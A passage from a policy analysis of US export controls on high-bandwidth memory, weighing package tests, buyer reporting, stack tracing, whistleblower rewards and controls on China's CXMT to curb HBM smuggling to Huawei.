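The most direct reform would be to judge a combined package by its memory as well as its processor. Simply deleting the exemption for such packages wouldn't be enough. The HBM threshold is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and for packaged memory the formula uses the area of the whole package. A weak processor with four HBM2E stacks, in a package 50 millimetres square, would score:

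*1,640 GB/s ÷ 2,500 mm² ≈ 0.7*

Four HBM3E stacks in the same package would score 1.9, still under the limit. Officials would have to measure each stack as if it were bare, or write a separate test for packages.

One such test could divide a package's total processing performance (TPP) by its memory bandwidth. A package with a lot of memory but very little computing power would score low.

| Package | TPP | Bandwidth, GB/s | TPP per GB/s |
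|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical decoy with four HBM2E stacks | 800 | 1,640 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3,200 | 4.0 |

The decoy is easy to tell from an Ascend but not from the H20, a real accelerator that Nvidia designed with weak computing and fast memory. Networking chips that use HBM to hold data in transit would also have low ratios. The ratio could therefore be used to select packages for closer inspection, but a ban based on it would also block lawful products. Sellers could respond by using better processors or putting fewer stacks in each package. Either change would raise the cost of each smuggled stack, though at $4,000 a stack some sellers could absorb the increase.

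The bureau could act sooner by publishing guidance on when processing counts as a package's "dominant function". TechRadar doubts that a decoy meets that condition even now. Guidance wouldn't deter someone who already knows the scheme is illegal, but a packaging house would find it much harder to say it thought the shipment was allowed.

### Checking the first buyer

Apart from stacks taken out of other products, all smuggled foreign HBM begins with a sale by SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The US could require these companies, their distributors and the packaging houses to report who buys stacks, how many they buy, and who receives the finished packages. The foundry rule already requires similar reporting for some logic chips.

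This would show how the smuggler's design firm in the 2026 route bought HBM3E in volume. While memory is scarce, its makers would lose almost nothing by turning such a customer away.

Reports would have to be frequent. About 65% of Faraday's 2025 mass production revenue above its 2024 average came in the first quarter, so a quarterly report would have reached officials after most of the goods had shipped. Monthly reports, or notice before large shipments, might have let officials ask who the customers were while the packages were still in Taiwan. The same records could also have cleared Faraday if the business was lawful.

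Reporting can track HBM only as far as the first buyer who lies. A trading company in Hong Kong can name a false customer, and smugglers can split their orders among several firms so that each order looks small. Reporting also can't cover stacks that are already on the mainland. It would place a moderate burden on lawful trade, which the bureau could reduce by exempting sales to approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD, which buy much of the world's HBM.

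Any such system would need South Korea's help, since most of the sales begin there and American officials can't easily inspect a Korean company's records. Patel and colleagues considered cooperation with South Korea critical because Samsung had supplied so much of China's memory.

### Tracing stacks that have already arrived

Serial numbers could help after memory has been diverted. If both memory makers and distributors had to record the buyer of every stack, the records would identify the company the memory leaked from, and the makers could stop supplying that company.

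Investigators might not need many chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a quarter of the 950DTs built in 2026 contain smuggled memory. With eight chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of these would be:

*1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%*

Getting eight working 950DTs out of China would be harder than reading them. Smugglers could also slow tracing by putting more companies between themselves and the memory maker. The cost to lawful trade would be small for the makers and somewhat larger for distributors that don't record individual stacks.

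### Warnings, rewards and more investigators

Grunewald and Akula propose that the bureau warn chipmakers, packaging houses and other vendors to watch for advanced HBM attached so that it is easy to remove. This would have been useful against the Taiwanese chain, where, according to SemiAnalysis, the packages were designed to be taken apart. It may be less useful now, because the workshops The Information describes crack or warp many of the stacks when removing them, which suggests that at least some packages use ordinary bonding. A warning about expensive memory on a nearly worthless processor would cover both kinds of package, and smugglers couldn't avoid it by changing the solder.

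They also want the bureau to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly supplied Chinese buyers through lightly assembled products, and to punish any that did. Proving what the companies knew is difficult. The whistleblower rewards in the Rounds–Warner bill could help most here, because a decoy scheme needs packaging engineers, couriers and workshop staff, any of whom might have messages that show its purpose.

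But the rewards would come from penalties, and a small design firm may have few assets that American authorities can seize, so an informant would have more to gain from reporting a large distributor or packaging house. Honest companies would bear little extra cost beyond handling mistaken or malicious complaints.

Somebody also has to follow up the tips. Grunewald and Akula ask Congress to give the bureau the $303 million in the president's budget request, an increase of 60%. Its current budget for policing every kind of controlled export is therefore about $190 million, roughly equal to the lower estimate of Faraday's unusual sales in 2025.

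### Controls on Chinese HBM

Grunewald and Akula propose adding CXMT to the Entity List. When they wrote in February 2026, CXMT was only on a narrower list that bars the US Department of War from doing business with it. They also propose listing packaging companies that support Huawei, pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its lithography machines in China, and restricting the tools for hybrid bonding, which makes a stack thinner by joining dies without solder bumps.

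Patel and colleagues agree about CXMT but warn against stopping there, because Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu can do steps that CXMT can't.

These measures would work slowly. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis finding that CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Controls on hybrid bonding would mostly affect later generations, because today's HBM stacks use solder. A servicing ban could take effect sooner, but it needs Dutch agreement, and listing CXMT would need Japan's agreement to be effective. Tokyo Electron gets 45% of its revenue from China, and Grunewald and Akula attribute CXMT's lenient treatment in 2024 to Japanese lobbying.

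Tighter equipment controls would burden lawful trade more than any other proposal. Most of CXMT's output is ordinary memory, which is in short supply worldwide. Samsung and SK Hynix also have factories in China, and Financial News expects the controls to make it harder for them to bring in tools and upgrade their production lines.

Some legislators also want to restrict CXMT's sales. In July 2026 they asked the Commerce Department to ban imports of Chinese memory chips and to get allies to do the same, after learning that Apple and other American companies wanted to buy the chips, according to *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026). Such a ban could lead CXMT to make more HBM, because losing foreign customers for its ordinary memory would give it more reason to move wafers to HBM.

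None of this blocks a smuggling route. If controls keep Chinese HBM scarce, Huawei's customers will pay more for Korean stacks, so governments that tighten controls on CXMT need to tighten enforcement against smuggling at the same time.

### What Beijing asked for

Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its controls on HBM and the tools for making it, but not for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. Patel and colleagues take the request as confirmation that memory was what held Huawei back.

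The case for relaxing the controls became stronger in one respect after January 2026, because it looks inconsistent to license Nvidia's H200 for China while refusing bare stacks of older memory. Grunewald and Akula answer that H200 sales are partly meant to draw Chinese buyers away from Huawei's Ascend chips, and that this aim makes it more important to keep memory from Huawei.

Relaxing the HBM controls could have let Huawei make far more AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, against about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. That is an upper limit, because 5 million chips would need 40 million HBM stacks and the memory makers were already short of capacity. At $15 per gigabyte, the stacks would cost almost $10 billion, more than half of what the world spent on HBM in 2024.

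The trade truce of November 2025 left the ban on HBM in place, but a plan to put CXMT on the Entity List appears to have stalled for diplomatic reasons.

### What the Korean makers stand to lose

The ban took away an important market for Samsung's older HBM, but in 2026 the company can sell its entire output in other markets. Companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, may become even larger customers, according to The Straits Times.

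The makers' remaining objections are about compliance costs, their Chinese factories, and American restrictions on accelerators that contain their memory. These concerns are real, but none is a reason to sell bare stacks to China. Reporting requirements would be easier to introduce now, because the makers' incentives could change when the shortage ends and Samsung again has older stacks with few buyers.

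### Do tighter controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

One argument is that the ban will help CXMT catch up, because Chinese designers who can't buy Korean memory will buy Chinese memory instead, providing money and test results. The argument has some merit, since without the ban CXMT would probably struggle to win customers from the Korean makers. *中 HBM의 추격… "韓과 기술격차 2년뿐* (임 and 박, 2026) reports an assessment that China is only two years behind South Korea in HBM, although its makers could not yet supply it reliably in volume. In February, Grunewald and Akula had put CXMT three to four years behind, though the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

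The reply is that China was going to build its own HBM anyway. Patel and colleagues think China has long aimed to control every layer of AI hardware, and CXMT was stockpiling tools before the ban took effect. Domestic supply has also grown more slowly than some expected. Grunewald and Akula's best guess was that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The arithmetic works only if they meant stacks. Later estimates imply fewer than 2 million stacks.

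The sales ban has probably helped CXMT find customers, while equipment controls have limited how much it can make for them. Relaxing the ban would take away some of those customers and delay Chinese HBM, but nobody has measured by how much, and Huawei would immediately get the memory it lacks. The substitution argument is stronger as a criticism of gaps in the equipment controls than as a case for relaxing the sales ban, because those gaps let CXMT buy much of the equipment it needs to supply a market that the ban has reserved for it.
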